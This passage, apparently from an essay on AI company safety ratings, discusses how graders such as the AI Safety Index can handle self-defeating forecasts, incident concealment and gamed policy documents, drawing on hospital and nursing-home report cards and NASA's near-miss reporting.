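Nursing homes had a reason to distort their reports of both falls, which are an outcome, and staffing, which is not. Who supplies the figures therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether they measure practices or outcomes. Ratings of policy documents are especially open to distortion because policies are easy to reword. G42 placed high in SaferAI's ranking after SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. This is not evidence of gaming, but a company that rewrote its framework purely for points would be hard to catch.

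### When a low grade prevents the harm it predicts

A rating can also look wrong because it prompted companies to improve. Suppose a grader publishes accurate grades for four companies with the same number of users, and the two with the lowest grades are embarrassed and fix their safeguards.

| Company | Grade | Incidents in the year before publication | Incidents in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
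| A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Before the grades are published, their correlation with incidents is about −0.99. Afterwards it is 0, and a researcher who looked only at the second year would call the rating useless. The rating is a self-defeating forecast because the low grades led to repairs that prevented 12 incidents, including most of those that would have shown the grades to be accurate.

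Something similar may have happened in New York. Hospitals that the state identified as having high death rates averaged 3.82 per cent before the announcement, compared with 2.55 per cent for all hospitals. The following year, their rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, almost to the average. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (2006) reports that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report card was published. Any deaths they would have caused later are missing from the record too.

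The usual remedy is to compare grades with results from before organisations could respond. New York did not publish its 1999 hospital figures until September 2002, so a researcher could test whether they predicted deaths in 2000 and 2001, although hospitals may have known their own results earlier. The delay also helps to distinguish responses from luck, because a hospital that had an unusually bad year by chance would probably improve the next year, before publication. An improvement that began only after September 2002 is more likely to be a response to the published figures.

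The AI Safety Index leaves much less time for such a test. Its reviewers' evidence ended on 3 June 2026 and the grades came out in July, so few incidents could have occurred in between. The Future of Life Institute could keep its grades secret for a year, but this would also delay any fixes they might prompt. It might be better to publish the grades at once and record what each company then changed. If incidents fell only at companies that had made fixes, it would be credible that the fixes had prevented some. Without such a record, a grader could claim that whenever a forecast of harm failed, the company had acted on the grade and prevented the harm.

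### Counting harm without encouraging concealment

Since 1976 the American space agency NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others to help aviation learn from near misses. It removes the names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally does not penalise pilots for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

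A similar system for AI could reveal which safeguards fail, but it would do little to help rank companies. Nobody would know how many near misses went unreported, so a company with many reports might just be more honest about them. There are also so few leading companies that the details of a case could identify the company without its name.

Some evidence from surgery suggests that private information can improve performance. *Cardiac surgery report cards*, a review of the early schemes, found it unclear whether deaths fell because states published the rates or because hospitals ran their own improvement programmes. Deaths were also falling in states that published nothing. *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) estimated that Pennsylvania's surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information about their own performance as to profit incentives. AI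 companies may respond differently, but a grader could at least tell each one privately how it compares with the others.

Giving credit for disclosure helps only if incidents don't cancel it out. If a company gains 2 points for a thorough search and loses 1 for each incident it finds, it will do better not to search whenever it expects to find more than two. The grader could publish a separate score for disclosure, and also make concealment expensive. Suppose an incident costs 1 point if the company discloses it, and k points if someone else exposes it first. If the chance of exposure is q, staying silent costs q × k points on average, so disclosure is the better choice when

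q × k > 1

If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, k has to be more than 5. The larger penalty should also apply to incidents that a company missed because it never looked. Otherwise, companies would have a reason not to look.

Outsiders can collect outcome data themselves, as OIG did with hospital bills and AISI did with its own hacking exercise. This makes failures harder to hide, but organisations may still be able to choose which cases are counted. Surgeons, for example, could refuse risky patients, even though deaths after surgery are hard to conceal.

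Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness, not only for those who had a particular operation. A hospital would then gain nothing by refusing to operate. California and Wisconsin published death rates this way, and the researchers found no robust evidence that surgeons there avoided sick patients. This support is weak, because the two states used less detailed data and their figures may have had little influence. For AI, an outside tester could choose the tasks and run all of them on every company's model, so that no company could skip the tests it was likely to fail.

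A grader can also use outcome data to set the weights of a rating without counting any company's incidents in that company's own grade. It could pool incidents and near misses from all the companies and award more points for the safeguards that go with fewer of them. This would weaken the incentive to hide incidents and reduce criterion contamination. With only nine companies, however, each supplies a large part of the evidence, so a company that had an incident despite using a filter could hide it to keep the filter's weight high. To prevent this, the grader could calculate each company's weights from the other eight companies' data, though so few cases would make the weights unreliable. Simulated attacks and near misses would provide more data. Companies would soon learn which safeguards earned the most points, so the grader would also have to check that the safeguards were in use and not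 just written in the framework.
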